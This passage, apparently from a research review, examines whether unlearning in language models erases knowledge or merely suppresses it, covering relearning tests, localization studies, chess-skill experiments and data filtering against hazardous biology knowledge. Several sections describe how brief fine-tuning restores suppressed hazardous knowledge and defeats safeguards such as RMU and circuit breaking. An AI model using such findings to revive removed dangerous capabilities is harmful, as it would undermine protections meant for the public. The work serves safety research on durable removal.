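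Gradient ascent also trains directly on the facts it is meant to remove, so it may damage the parts specific to those facts much more than fine-tuning on other facts does. This would fit the lower success rates that Hu and colleagues saw after longer unlearning. One could test this by subtracting the largest direction from the weight changes that unlearning made and checking whether the answers come back without retraining. The test requires the original weights, which a model's developer would have.

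### Where the recovered facts were

The unlearned weights must have contained the TOFU titles and names, because these were invented and models that had never been taught them produced none when given the same text. The WMDP scores lack such a control, but a hundred training steps on random web pages seem unlikely to have taught so much hazardous knowledge.

The recoveries don't show which weights held the facts. In the simple model of Palit and colleagues, the shift that hides the old facts is written into the same matrix that helps store them. In Deeb and Roger's two-part model, the facts were in one half and their suppression was in the other. Further training brought the facts back in both cases, so a recovery can't show whether hidden facts are in the same part of the model as whatever hides them.

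Finding the weights that cause the suppression doesn't show where the old facts are stored either. Palit and colleagues restored different groups of weights in their transformer to the values they had before fine-tuning. Restoring the attention weights that write information into the running signal removed 84% of the common shift. In a version of the model that also had feed-forward layers, those layers and the attention weights each accounted for about half. These figures show where fine-tuning wrote the shift, but the old facts may be in different weights.

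An experiment by Hu and colleagues offers some evidence about location. They retrained a version of Zephyr-7B after RMU had scrambled the activations at a particular layer. Multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP rose from 30.9% to 48.1%, close to the original model's 51.8%. But the quality of its written answers, which GPT-4 graded from 1 to 10, rose only from 1.89 to 2.24, compared with 5.92 for the original model. When the researchers set the affected layer to zero before retraining, the quality of the written answers rose to 4.84, although multiple-choice accuracy reached only 40.3%.

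If that layer had been the main store of the knowledge, deleting it should have made the written answers worse. It seems instead to have blocked knowledge stored elsewhere, though the lower multiple-choice accuracy suggests it still did something useful. The model may have relearned some of the material, because the retraining text covered related subjects and Hu and colleagues don't say whether they held the layer at zero during retraining.

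## Whether removal at the right place lasts

Since unlearning can leave the stored knowledge untouched, an obvious remedy is to find the weights that store a fact and change only those. Two studies seem to disagree about whether this helps. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, put facts into a known part of a model and found that unlearning them there worked no better than unlearning them elsewhere. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found that where they unlearned facts greatly affected how many came back after retraining.

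### Editing a fact away from where it was traced

The same disagreement came up earlier over editing, where the aim is to replace a fact with a different one. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether causal tracing, a popular way to locate facts, tells researchers which layer to edit. Causal tracing runs a model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", first normally and then with random noise added to the name of the subject. In this example, the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then copies the normal activations of a few neighbouring layers into the noisy run and measures how much of the lost probability returns:

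tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_normal − p_noisy).

If the copied activations raise the probability to 0.6, the effect is about 0.65.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers. For each fact, they then tried to make the model give a false answer using ROME, a method that makes a small change to the weights of one feed-forward layer. If tracing had found where the model stores a fact, edits should have worked best in the layers with the largest tracing effects. But at layer 6, which ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

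The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably came from failures at that one layer. The high success rate is more informative, because if an edit can overwrite a fact at almost any layer, its success at one layer is very weak evidence that the model stores the fact there. Tracing was also a poor guide for other editing methods and other goals, including the one closest to unlearning, making the true answer less likely. It never explained more than another 3.2% of the variation.

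Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a fact builds up over many layers, so an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They conclude that tracing and editing test different things. Tracing finds activations that carry the fact, and editing finds weights that can change the output. Neither directly identifies the weights that store the fact, so the mismatch between the two could also mean that tracing is bad at finding those weights.

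### Facts stored in a known tenth of the value vectors

Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the storage site themselves. They worked with the feed-forward part of each layer, which turns its input x into a list of coefficients m₁, m₂ and so on, and then adds up one vector for each coefficient:

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ.

The vectors v are called value vectors. On one influential account, the coefficient measures how well the input matches a pattern, and the value vector adds the information that goes with that pattern. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 value vectors.

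Lee and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on 90% of the TOFU questions about invented authors, updating all the weights. They then trained only a random 10% of the value vectors on the remaining questions, so everything the model learned from these questions went into the chosen vectors. Finally, they unlearned the same questions twice from the same starting point, once changing only the vectors that held the facts and once changing only a different random 10% of the vectors.

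Lee and colleagues compared the two versions using extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete by itself. If it can finish a ten-word answer after seeing the first four words, its extraction strength is 0.6. A good unlearning method lowers this number on the forget set and keeps it high on the retain set. Stronger unlearning usually lowers it on both, so they mixed the weights of the original and unlearned models in steps of 5% and plotted forgetting against retention for every mixture. Their trade-off score is the area under this curve. A perfect method would score 1. If the original model knew every answer, a method that destroyed knowledge of both sets at the same rate would score about 0.5.

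| Method | Llama, true site | Llama, other site | OLMo, true site | OLMo, other site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

(Weighted gradient ascent concentrates on words that the model predicts confidently. DPO, direct preference optimization, here trains the model to prefer answers like "I don't know".)

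The true site scored higher in four of the eight comparisons and lower in the other four. Every p-value was above 0.3. With five random seeds per comparison, the experiment could have missed a difference of about 0.02, but that would be small compared with the differences between methods. A second test, on invented personal records, gave 0.482 for the true site and 0.473 for the other site.

Most of these scores are not far above 0.5, so none of the methods was very selective at either site. Lee and colleagues also measured forgetting at the point where a model had lost 5% of its general usefulness. These forgetting scores ranged from −8.6 to −14.3, where a score near zero means that the model's answers are statistically hard to tell apart from those of a model that never learned the facts. A benefit from choosing the right site might be easier to see with a method that removes the facts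 more cleanly.

The overlap between forgotten and retained knowledge may limit the trade-off more than location does. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model, using the same data and three unlearning methods throughout. Models that kept the two kinds of knowledge more separate had better trade-offs with all three methods. In the experiment of Lee and colleagues, the forgotten and retained questions were very similar in form, regardless of which vectors were allowed to change.

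Lee and colleagues also tested three published ways of finding the right vectors. The first, Activations, picks the vectors that contribute most while the model processes the forgotten text. MemFlex picks vectors whose training gradients are large for the forget set and point in a different direction from those for the retain set. WAGLE estimates how much a change would help forgetting and subtracts the expected harm to retention. On Llama, these methods scored 0.522, 0.491 and 0.525, while random vectors scored 0.529. On OLMo, random vectors scored 0.582, while the best of the three methods scored only 0.542.

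These comparisons may be a little unfair to MemFlex and WAGLE, which were not designed to select value vectors. In follow-up tests on Llama, WAGLE sometimes beat random selection by 0.005, but it always did worse on the second measure of forgetting.

### How other weights can silence a fact

The formula for the feed-forward output shows how unlearning can suppress an answer by changing the wrong vectors. Suppose learning about an author changed some value vectors so that they add 3 to the score of the right answer. Unlearning can change those vectors back, or it can leave them alone and change other vectors that are active on the same question so that they subtract 3. The output is the same in both cases.

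Lee and colleagues got a similar result when they stopped training on the final answers and instead trained the model to match the feed-forward outputs, at every layer, of the model that had never learned the forgotten questions. Changing the wrong vectors matched these outputs about as well as changing the right ones, so even a close match doesn't show that unlearning reached the stored facts.

The wrong-site version can't have erased the facts, because the vectors that held them never changed. Putting the other 10% back to its earlier values would recover the original model exactly. Restoring earlier values would remove the facts perfectly only at the true site.

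Lee and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning doesn't depend on one fixed set of weights. That is reasonable for suppression, which their scores measure. But they didn't retrain the unlearned models, so they didn't test whether suppression lasts longer when the edit is made at the true site. Suppression from an edit at the wrong site may not last, since retraining easily undid the suppression in Deeb and Roger's two-part model.

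### Looking a fact up and reading it out

Guo, Syed and colleagues distinguish two stages in recalling a fact. When a model processes an athlete's name, early feed-forward layers look up information about that person, such as which sport they play, and add it to the signal passed between layers. Later components use this information to predict the next word. Damage to either stage can stop the model from answering, but if only the later stage is damaged, the model still looks up the information.

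A made-up example shows why this matters for retraining. Suppose every forgotten fact has two possible answers, coded as +1 and −1. A stored number sᵢ gives the right answer to question i, and a shared readout strength g carries it to the output:

outputᵢ = g × sᵢ.

At first g = 1 and every answer is right. Unlearning could set either g or every sᵢ to zero. Either change makes all the outputs zero, so the model guesses, and a test of suppression would give both versions the same score.

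We can then retrain the model on ten of the facts, using gradient descent on the squared error. If unlearning had set g to zero, the stored answers are intact and training on any of the ten facts moves g in the same direction. g returns to about 0.96, which also restores the facts left out of the retraining. If unlearning had set the stored numbers to zero, retraining restores only the ten it uses, and the model's answers for the rest are still guesses.

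Guo, Syed and colleagues looked for the two stages in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using a list of 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. They identified one set of components by their effect on the output, using causal tracing and a faster approximation called attribution patching. They expected these methods to favour readout components, which are used for many facts and act more directly on the answer.

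For the lookup set, Guo, Syed and colleagues trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. The probes became much more accurate between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models. They took the feed-forward parts of these layers as the place where the model looks up the sport, which leaves out some attention heads in the same layers that also seemed to affect the information.

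Probes of this kind don't work when a dataset has too many different answers. CounterFact, a collection of varied facts, is such a dataset, so the researchers worked backwards from the output instead. They found the components that directly affected the score of the right answer, then the feed-forward layers that had the most influence on the answer through those components.

The lookup and output-based sets had the same number of weights but could overlap. For one group of CounterFact facts, the components chosen by causal tracing included 36% of the lookup weights, and those chosen by attribution patching included 9%.

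*TULIP* (2026) describes another way to find where an answer has formed. It takes one hidden state from a model that knows a fact and inserts it into a model that was never taught the fact. The second model's later layers can't supply the fact, so if that model answers correctly, the inserted state must have contained the answer. *TULIP* recommends unlearning the part of the computation that forms the answer rather than the part that reads it out. The test shows that the answer has formed by a certain layer, but any earlier layer could have contributed.

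### How many athletes' sports came back

In their main retraining experiment, Guo, Syed and colleagues randomly chose 16 or 64 athletes and edited the models to replace each athlete's correct sport with one of the other two, changing only the selected components. They then applied the split-half test, retraining the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and testing them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the other half's true sports after edits to output-based components, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

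These figures appear to be plain accuracies. If so, the 20% is below the 33% expected from guessing among three sports, probably because the models were still giving many of the false answers they had been taught. Someone who knows how the editing worked could rule out a reliably false answer and guess correctly half the time, so such answers still provide about 0.58 bits of information about the correct sport. The 63% is also above this 50%, which is fairly good evidence that the original facts had survived, although the test halves contained only 8 or 32 athletes.

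Editing the lookup layers had a clear advantage only over editing the output-based components. According to an appendix, editing the whole model, all the feed-forward layers, or randomly chosen components was "competitive" with editing the lookup layers. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the output-based components are a bad place to edit than that the lookup layers are a uniquely good one.

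The difference also appeared in only one task. When the researchers changed the sport of every player of one sport to golf, retraining brought back all the answers, wherever the edit had been made. Those facts weren't independent, because a model that relearned half the basketball players could answer "basketball" for the others. On CounterFact, no version regained more than 7%, so the test was too weak to distinguish between them.

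Other tests on the athletes fit the distinction between lookup and readout. The researchers made models unlearn the sport of every basketball player and then asked the models for it in two ways.

| Weights allowed to change | Right sport, usual sentence | Right sport, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching components | 0% | 77% |
| Causal tracing components | 20% | 85% |
| Lookup layers | 0% | 11% |
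| All feed-forward layers | 0% | 28% |
| Whole model | 0% | 20% |
| Random components | 95% | 82% |

Unlearning in the components chosen by attribution patching stopped the model from ever completing the usual sentence correctly, but it could still give most of the answers in another format. Again, unlearning in the lookup layers worked only modestly better than unlearning in the whole model. Unlearning in random components hardly suppressed the facts, unlike the random vectors in Lee and colleagues' experiment, but the researchers had not tuned the learning rate for random components, which could explain the poor result.

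They also trained probes on athletes they had not edited and applied them to the edited ones. After output-based edits, the probes identified the original sport in early layers with almost 100% accuracy. After lookup edits, the probes identified it less often, and the activations moved steadily towards the new answer. Part of this contrast is automatic, because an edit to late layers can't change activations in earlier ones. The contrast still shows that after output-based edits the model kept looking up the old sport, and only its later use of that information had changed. In Gemma-2-9B, editing the whole model or random feed-forward layers gave probe results about as good as editing the lookup layers.

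### Why the two studies are compatible

Lee and colleagues measured how well unlearning suppressed facts, while Guo, Syed and colleagues measured how many facts returned. When Guo, Syed and colleagues used the usual test of an edit, with the same sentence used in training, all the locations did about equally well. Differences appeared only when they changed the question format or retrained the model. Similarly, Xiao and colleagues found that models with matched forgetting scores recovered by different amounts.

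The studies also compared different kinds of places. Lee and colleagues drew both their regions at random from the whole model, so each had about the same share of vectors in every layer. Their result therefore provides little evidence about whether early or late layers are better places to remove a skill. Guo, Syed and colleagues compared components that play different roles and are mostly at different depths.

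Depth can affect suppression too. *KUDA* (2026) reports a better balance between forgetting and usefulness when unlearning targets layers where the feed-forward part had a large causal effect, rather than layers where attention did. But unlearning worked poorly in some early layers with large feed-forward effects, and in some of the deepest layers. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (Guo and colleagues), which replicated the split-half test, found that changing only the last two layers led to poor unlearning, even though the gradients there were large.

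It isn't settled which depth is best to edit. In *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026), changing a few middle and late layers of Llama-3.2-1B worked well, while changing only the first few gave weak forgetting and did more damage. This seems to conflict with the athlete experiment, where editing the early lookup layers worked. However, *Forgetting Only What Matters* tested recovery with reworded questions and different question templates, without retraining. A late edit could pass that test by blocking the readout in several formats while leaving the facts in place.

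*Where Identity Lives* (2026) studies models that handle both images and text. In response to Hase and colleagues' finding, it uses tests of the weights alongside causal tracing. One test transplants weights between models. This is closer to a test of storage than causal tracing is, because it moves the weights themselves instead of the activations they produce.

### Retraining after removal at a known site

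Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, combine retraining, which Lee and colleagues' experiment lacks, with a known storage site, which Guo, Syed and colleagues' lacks. They continued the pretraining of OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B on a mixture of ordinary text and invented personal profiles, which included email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the profiles into six groups and let each group change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. When each group could change only 1% or 2%, the models didn't memorize the profiles well enough to be useful. (Models with regions assigned during training are covered more fully below.)

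Boglioni and colleagues used three of the groups as the forget set and unlearned them with gradient difference, changing only the weights that held them. They compared this with three methods that weren't given the location: MemFlex, the editing method AlphaEdit, and SimNPO, a simpler form of NPO.

They scored each method by the probability that a random weight from the true site changed more than a random weight from outside it. They also allowed scores based on the direction of the change, and reported the most favourable score. A method that changes weights indiscriminately scores 0.5. On email addresses in the smaller model, AlphaEdit and MemFlex scored 0.500 and SimNPO 0.515, while the method that was given the location scored 0.915. The low scores are partly due to the experimental design, since AlphaEdit and MemFlex select whole components, while the profiles were scattered over individual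 weights in every component.

To test whether the removal lasted, Boglioni and colleagues trained the unlearned models on questions about other people's profiles. They then asked about each forgotten profile 200 times and counted how many of 100 profiles leaked at least once. For email addresses, models unlearned at the true site leaked the fewest profiles. Those unlearned with SimNPO leaked more, and those unlearned with AlphaEdit or MemFlex leaked a large share.

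This supports the idea that removal at the right place lasts longer, but the methods had not suppressed the addresses equally well before retraining. After unlearning at the true site, the smaller model still got 1.6% of the words and word pieces in the addresses right, compared with 18% after SimNPO, 37% after MemFlex and 63% after AlphaEdit. The methods ranked in much the same order after retraining. SimNPO and the true-site method had both suppressed nearly all of the phone and driver's licence numbers in the smaller model, and on these they were equally resistant to retraining.

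Largely the same profiles leaked after unlearning at the true site as after SimNPO. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that some facts are harder to unlearn than others. Some of the leaked email addresses could also be lucky guesses, because an address is often predictable from a name and the model had 200 attempts. Testing a model that was not trained on the profiles would show how often such guesses succeed.

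A clearer benefit of unlearning at the true site was that it did less damage to the model overall. In the larger model, SimNPO lowered accuracy on the MMLU exam by 25 to 31 percentage points, while unlearning at the true site lowered it by at most 1.5. Some of SimNPO's resistance to retraining may therefore come from general damage, as it did for some of the collapsed models in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*.

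The lower damage seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, who found no better trade-off at the true site. But Boglioni and colleagues changed both the unlearning method and the location. They did not apply gradient difference to an equally large set of wrong weights, so they can't say how much of the benefit came from the location.

Two other papers from 2026 looked for signs of lasting removal in models whose storage sites are unknown. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that the total distance the weights move is a poor guide to whether removal will last. The paper predicts more resistance to retraining when the changes fall mainly on weights critical for the forgotten material and spare those critical for the rest. But a weight can be critical because it reads out a fact stored elsewhere, so this measure doesn't necessarily identify where the fact is stored.

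The TRIAGE results show that a change aimed at the right knowledge can still fail to last. Among eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, those that had changed more internally on the forgotten material tended to recover more after retraining, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Part of the correlation comes from versions that had hardly changed and so had little to recover. But the versions unlearned with RMU and its adaptive variant had changed a great deal on the forgotten material and little elsewhere, and they still regained much of what they had lost.

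Combining the designs of Lee and colleagues and Boglioni and colleagues would test the effect of location directly. Researchers could unlearn facts at the true site in one copy of a model and at an equally large wrong site in another, using the same method and stopping at the same level of suppression. They could then retrain both copies, and a third that had never learned the facts, on half of them. If the other half returned only in the wrong-site copy, the location would explain the difference. If it returned in both unlearned copies, unlearning would have failed to erase the facts even where the researchers knew they were stored.

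## How fast a model learns a skill it was never taught

The third copy in that experiment, the one that never learned the facts, would show how much the retraining teaches by itself. This control matters even more for general skills than for separate facts, because any data used for retraining will usually teach the skill.

Researchers have used relearning speed to judge removal for some time. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes relearn time, the number of epochs an unlearned model needs to regain its original accuracy on the removed data. Deeb and Roger pointed out that this count alone has no reliable baseline. A refinement called the Anamnesis Index adds one by dividing the relearn time by the time a never-taught control needs. A model counts as recovered once it comes within a set margin of the original accuracy. An index near one suggests effective unlearning, and a much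 lower value suggests that something is left. Savings, as a share of the control's training, are one minus the index.

How to interpret relearning then depends on how fast a control model, one never taught the skill, learns it. Two epochs of training restored DistilBERT's place names, but nobody knows how fast a control would have learned them. In November 2026, Marosi and Antal measured this speed for several skills and found that their never-taught models learned surprisingly fast.

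### Chess models with no training on replies to check

A chess player whose king is under attack (in check) must move the king, capture the attacker or block the attack. Marosi and Antal trained language models to predict the next move in online games, where about 7% of positions had a king in check. For the never-taught models, they kept the replies to check in the games but excluded them from the training loss, so no weight update rewarded a model for predicting one. Later they put the replies back into the loss and counted how many tokens (here, moves) a model needed before it gave legal moves 60% of its probability when the king was in check.

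They express the result as an acquisition cost:

acquisition cost = (tokens needed after the replies return) / (tokens a same-size model needs from random weights).

They also needed to measure how good a model already was at the rest of chess. They used background loss, which is the prediction error, in nats, on held-out positions outside the withheld ones. A loss of L means that the model typically gives the correct move a probability of e^(−L), which is about 11% at 2.21 nats and 20% at 1.62 nats. A lower background loss therefore means a better player.

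Starting from a checkpoint at 2.21 nats, a model with 64 million weights needed 10.9% as many tokens to learn the skill as it did from scratch. That share fell to 0.9% at 1.88 nats and 0.25% at 1.62, where the model needed about 270,000 tokens, or two update steps, rather than 110 million. For the best checkpoints of all the chess models, which had up to 431 million weights, the upper bounds on this share ranged from 0.10% to 0.78%.

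These percentages exclude 50 preparatory steps, none of which included a reply to check. Those steps eased the model back into training and rebuilt the training algorithm's running averages of past gradients, which the saved checkpoints didn't include. Counting them raises the range to 3.1% to 7.5%. The lower range is a better guide to how much data about the skill a model needs, and the higher range to how much training it needs in total.

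The models learned so quickly because they had little left to learn. Before the replies returned, the 64-million-weight model gave 48% of its probability in check positions to moves that would have been legal if the king were safe. A fully taught model gave such moves 2%. Eight steps after the replies returned, that share had fallen to 14%, and the probability of legal moves had risen from 44% to 73%. The relative probabilities of the legal replies hardly changed. The model could already apply the rules for how the pieces move and tell good replies from bad ones, so it mainly had to learn not to ignore a check.

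A model can learn this fast even from a low starting score. Marosi and Antal also trained models on SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as strings of characters and uses matching digits to mark where a ring of atoms closes. A model with no training on the closing digits gave the right one a probability of 0.04%. Two update steps with those digits back in the loss raised the probability to 36%. Someone who saw only these two numbers might well conclude that the skill had been there all along, but hidden.

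### A false rule that is just as hard

A trained network might learn any new task faster than a random one. To measure how much of the speedup was specific to chess, Marosi and Antal created a false rule by applying one fixed permutation to the labels of all replies to check. For example, whenever the right reply was to move the king from g1 to h1, the model might have to write "a2 to a4". The false rule is as predictable as the true one, and models starting from random weights needed almost the same number of tokens to learn each (within a factor of 1.06).

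The never-taught checkpoints needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the false rule as to learn the true one. In one test, a 9.7-million-weight model learned the true rule with about 0.8% of the tokens needed from scratch, which made it about 127 times as fast as a fresh model. It needed 12.7 times as many tokens for the false rule, or about 10% of the from-scratch amount. Roughly a factor of ten in the speedup therefore came from knowledge that would help with either rule, and the remaining factor of 12.7 came from knowledge that fits the real game. The second factor may be an underestimate, because a model that can work out the true reply could learn the false rule as a translation of it.

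The result was similar in a 7-billion-parameter language model that had processed text about capital cities but had never been trained to predict their names. The model needed 12 times as many tokens to learn a false assignment of capitals to countries as to learn the true one when training started from its final checkpoint, but only 1.3 times as many when training started from random weights.

The permuted rule is a good control for general trainability, but it can't detect a lost skill. Models that had never learned the skill also learned it much faster than an equally difficult false one. A pruned model could therefore relearn the true skill 12 times as fast as the false one without having kept a copy of it.

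### Models that had lost the skill

The most useful experiment here compares never-taught models with fully taught chess models from which Marosi and Antal had removed the skill. They removed it in four ways: further training without replies to check for 8 million tokens, the same training for 64 million tokens, gradient ascent on the replies, and a method like RMU that pushed the activations at positions in check towards a fixed random direction.

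Each comparison began with a taught and a never-taught model of the same size, random seed and amount of training, whose background losses differed by at most 0.015 nats. To allow for any head start, if the taught model still gave legal moves a probability of 45% after the skill was removed, tokens were counted for the never-taught model only once it had also reached 45%. Both models then had to reach 60%.

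From the same starting point, models never taught chess needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn it as models that had once had the skill needed to relearn it. The ratio was 4 to 11 for ring-closing digits and 0.8 to 2.7 for English subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "is" or "are". If R is this ratio, the savings are 1 − 1/R.

| Removed skill | Never-taught tokens / tokens after removal | Savings |
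|---|---|---|
| Replies to check | 5 to 20 | 80% to 95% |
| Ring-closing digits | 4 to 11 | 75% to 91% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.8 to 2.7 | −25% to 63% |

For replies to check, savings this large suggest that a trace of the skill survived. The same is true of the ring-closing digits, although those models recovered in one to three update steps, so each ratio could be off by a factor of about 1.5. For agreement, the savings at the low end are negative, which means the never-taught model learned faster. Fast relearning of agreement is therefore weak evidence that anything survived.

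The agreement result doesn't show that removal had erased the skill, though. After removal, these models still gave the right verb form the higher probability 61% to 74% of the time, while never-taught models were at chance. The comparison therefore covered only the last part of the improvement from chance, and it is based on just seven pairs.

The wrong control would hide all of these differences. Compared with a model with random weights, even the never-taught chess models had "savings" of more than 99%, although they had no earlier skill to recover. A suitable control has to have all the knowledge of the pruned or unlearned model except the skill.

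The chess ratios also leave out the clearest cases. Of the 52 chess models with the skill removed, 26 were already at the 60% level when the replies returned to the loss, so they needed none of the returned data. After gradient ascent, ordinary chess training without any replies to check was enough to revive the skill. Within 12 steps, legal moves rose to between 81% and 91% of the combined probability of legal moves and moves that leave the king in check. In never-taught models, this share moved by less than three points. This is strong evidence that gradient ascent had only hidden the skill.

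Savings in relearning can also reveal a trace of a skill that unrelated training misses. Marosi and Antal removed the ring-closing skill by misdirecting activations, then trained the models for 240 more steps without the closing digits. Afterward, the probability of those digits was between 1% and 9%, which is consistent with erasure. Yet once the digits returned, these models reached the target level with a sixth to a quarter of the tokens that never-taught models needed.

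Some of the savings may come from better play in general, because better players learn the skill faster. Models that had trained for another 64 million tokens without the replies were slightly better players by the time the replies returned, with a background loss up to 0.12 nats lower than that of their controls. The other three kinds of removal kept the difference within 0.04 nats, so better play affects their savings much less.

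A leaky control has the opposite effect. Chess models that had trained on 3% of the replies to check needed a quarter as much later training as models that had trained on none. If a proper control would take eight times as long as the unlearned model, a control with that much exposure would take twice as long, and the savings would fall from 88% to 50%.

These figures don't show where the trace was, because Marosi and Antal did not delete a region. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes a way to look for it by retraining speech models on a forgotten first language and comparing them with models that appear never to have learned it. The experiment then swaps a block of consecutive layers between the two kinds of model, lets the joins adapt on the later language, and measures relearning again. If the speed advantage moves with certain layers, those layers probably contain the trace. A pruning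 study could use the same method.

### How much of the network has to change

Marosi and Antal also took chess models that had never been taught to answer checks and tested how much of the network had to change to learn the skill. They froze most of the weights and trained only one block or small low-rank adapters. A single block in the upper half of the model, or an adapter of rank 4 or 16, could learn the skill with 1.3 to 7.4 times the tokens that the whole network needed, which was still a small fraction of the tokens needed to train from scratch. In the 64-million-weight models, training only the first block took 39 to 50 times as many tokens as training the whole network, and in smaller models it failed.

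If training one block restores a skill, that doesn't show the skill was stored in that block. Here, training a single block was enough to complete a skill that had never been stored anywhere, and several different blocks worked.

The completed skill also depended on the rest of the network. In one 64-million-weight model, the returned replies changed the weights by about 1.5% of their total size. Marosi and Antal added this change to other checkpoints from the same training run. It raised the probability of legal moves to about 60% or slightly higher at every later checkpoint, without further training. It helped less at earlier checkpoints and had no effect in a model trained from a different random seed. Similarly, the few thousand fine-tuned values that Panigrahi and colleagues grafted worked only with the right base model.

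The knowledge that made learning fast was spread over many layers. When Marosi and Antal joined the lower blocks of an early checkpoint to the upper blocks of a late one, or the reverse, the combined model learned at a speed between those of the two originals. They also damaged the representation that seemed most relevant by removing a small set of directions in the activations that encoded which squares were under attack when the model considered moving the king. They kept these directions out during training, but the model needed only 2.9% more training to learn to answer checks. The removal had eliminated 50% to 64% of the measured influence of attacked squares on king moves, so some of the information was still available.

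### Language models trained without medicine

Filtering the pretraining data can produce models that were never taught a subject closer to hazardous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages with medical content filtered out. They compared three filters. The first dropped whole documents about medicine. The second let the model read medical words but removed them from the loss, much as Marosi and Antal did with chess. The third replaced medical words with a blank marker, so the model never saw them.

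The researchers also made an unfiltered model unlearn medicine with RMU. Then they trained every model on medical research articles until it predicted such articles as well as the unfiltered original, using whichever learning rate worked fastest for each model. Among the models with 1.8 billion weights, the RMU model reached that level first.

| Never-taught control | Tokens needed, relative to RMU | Savings of the RMU model |
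|---|---|---|
| Medical documents dropped | 1.5 times | 33% |
| Medical words out of the loss | 3 times | 67% |
| Medical words hidden | 13 times | 92% |

Every row uses the same unlearned model, so the rise in savings from 33% to 92% comes only from the choice of control. The first control's training data certainly still contained a lot of medical text, because the classifier found medical words in about 77% of documents and the filter dropped only 18% of all documents. The last control is the cleanest, but it may slightly exaggerate the savings because that model also had to learn words that were absent from its training data.

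By each of these comparisons, RMU had left traces of the skill. The unlearned model started with about three times the prediction error of the model with hidden medical words, but its error dropped steeply in the first few steps and then fell more slowly, while the filtered models improved gradually. This pattern would be expected if retraining first undoes the suppression of what the model already knows and then teaches it the rest.

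A filtered model that learns a skill slowly can still catch up with an unfiltered one. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested a 3-billion-weight model trained without viral proteins. Its predictions about viral proteins were clearly worse than an unfiltered model's at first, but no measurable gap remained after it had trained on the withheld data. Full recovery is therefore not evidence that a model had the skill before retraining.

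Slow recovery doesn't prove that a skill is absent either. *DETER* (2026) describes a method that suppresses medical knowledge during pretraining instead of afterwards. At about a billion weights, the suppressed model needed 20 times as much fine-tuning on medical text as a model trained on filtered data, so its savings were strongly negative. But it can't have had less medical knowledge than a model with no medical training. Something in its weights must have resisted the retraining, and such resistance could also hide knowledge.

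### Hazardous biology and 300 million tokens

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, after filtering out text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by training them for roughly 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology papers they had filtered out.

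The filtered models resisted this retraining throughout, as measured by WMDP's hazardous biology test. The best existing post-training safeguards failed more than ten times sooner. One of these was circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that redirects the activations for harmful text.

O'Brien and colleagues also retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. This provides much of the control that Doshi and Cooper Stickland's experiment lacked, where training on web pages after unlearning restored nearly all of the WMDP score. The two experiments used different models and texts, but it now seems very unlikely that general text could have taught Doshi and Cooper Stickland's models so much hazardous biology.

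The resistance to biology papers is harder to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues say that 300 million tokens is not a large amount, and an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good data to be the bottleneck. They also used one fixed learning rate, 15 to 50 times lower than the rates that worked fastest for Rathi and Radford. Larger models usually need lower rates, but a more thorough search might have found a faster attack.

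Marosi and Antal point out that this budget was only 0.055% of the pretraining tokens. They retrained their own 7-billion-weight model for much longer. They had filtered out all but 3% of the documents about Rust, a programming language. When they resumed training on unfiltered text, the model closed half of its gap in predicting Rust terms after 9.4 million tokens. An unfiltered model had needed 450 million tokens to reach the same accuracy. The retrained model closed nine tenths of the gap after 341 million tokens.

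Shares of pretraining are a poor basis for comparing these two studies. About 0.2% of the unfiltered text was Rust, so the 9.4 million tokens included roughly 21,000 tokens of it. O'Brien and colleagues used thousands of times as much text about the missing subject, and their models still resisted relearning. A better explanation for the different results may be that Rust shares a good deal with other programming languages, whereas questions about hazardous biology often depend on specific facts. The Rust model had also been trained on about 259,000 tokens of Rust before the filter was lifted. Counting those, it had been trained on 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model at the same accuracy, a much smaller reduction than the 21,000 tokens alone would suggest.

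How fast a model appears to learn the skill also depends on the test. After 63 million tokens of retraining, the Rust model had closed more than three quarters of the gap in predicting terms, but only 17% of the small programs it wrote compiled, about the same as before retraining. After 500 million tokens it reached 37%, still below the 45% at which the unfiltered model had started.

### As models improve

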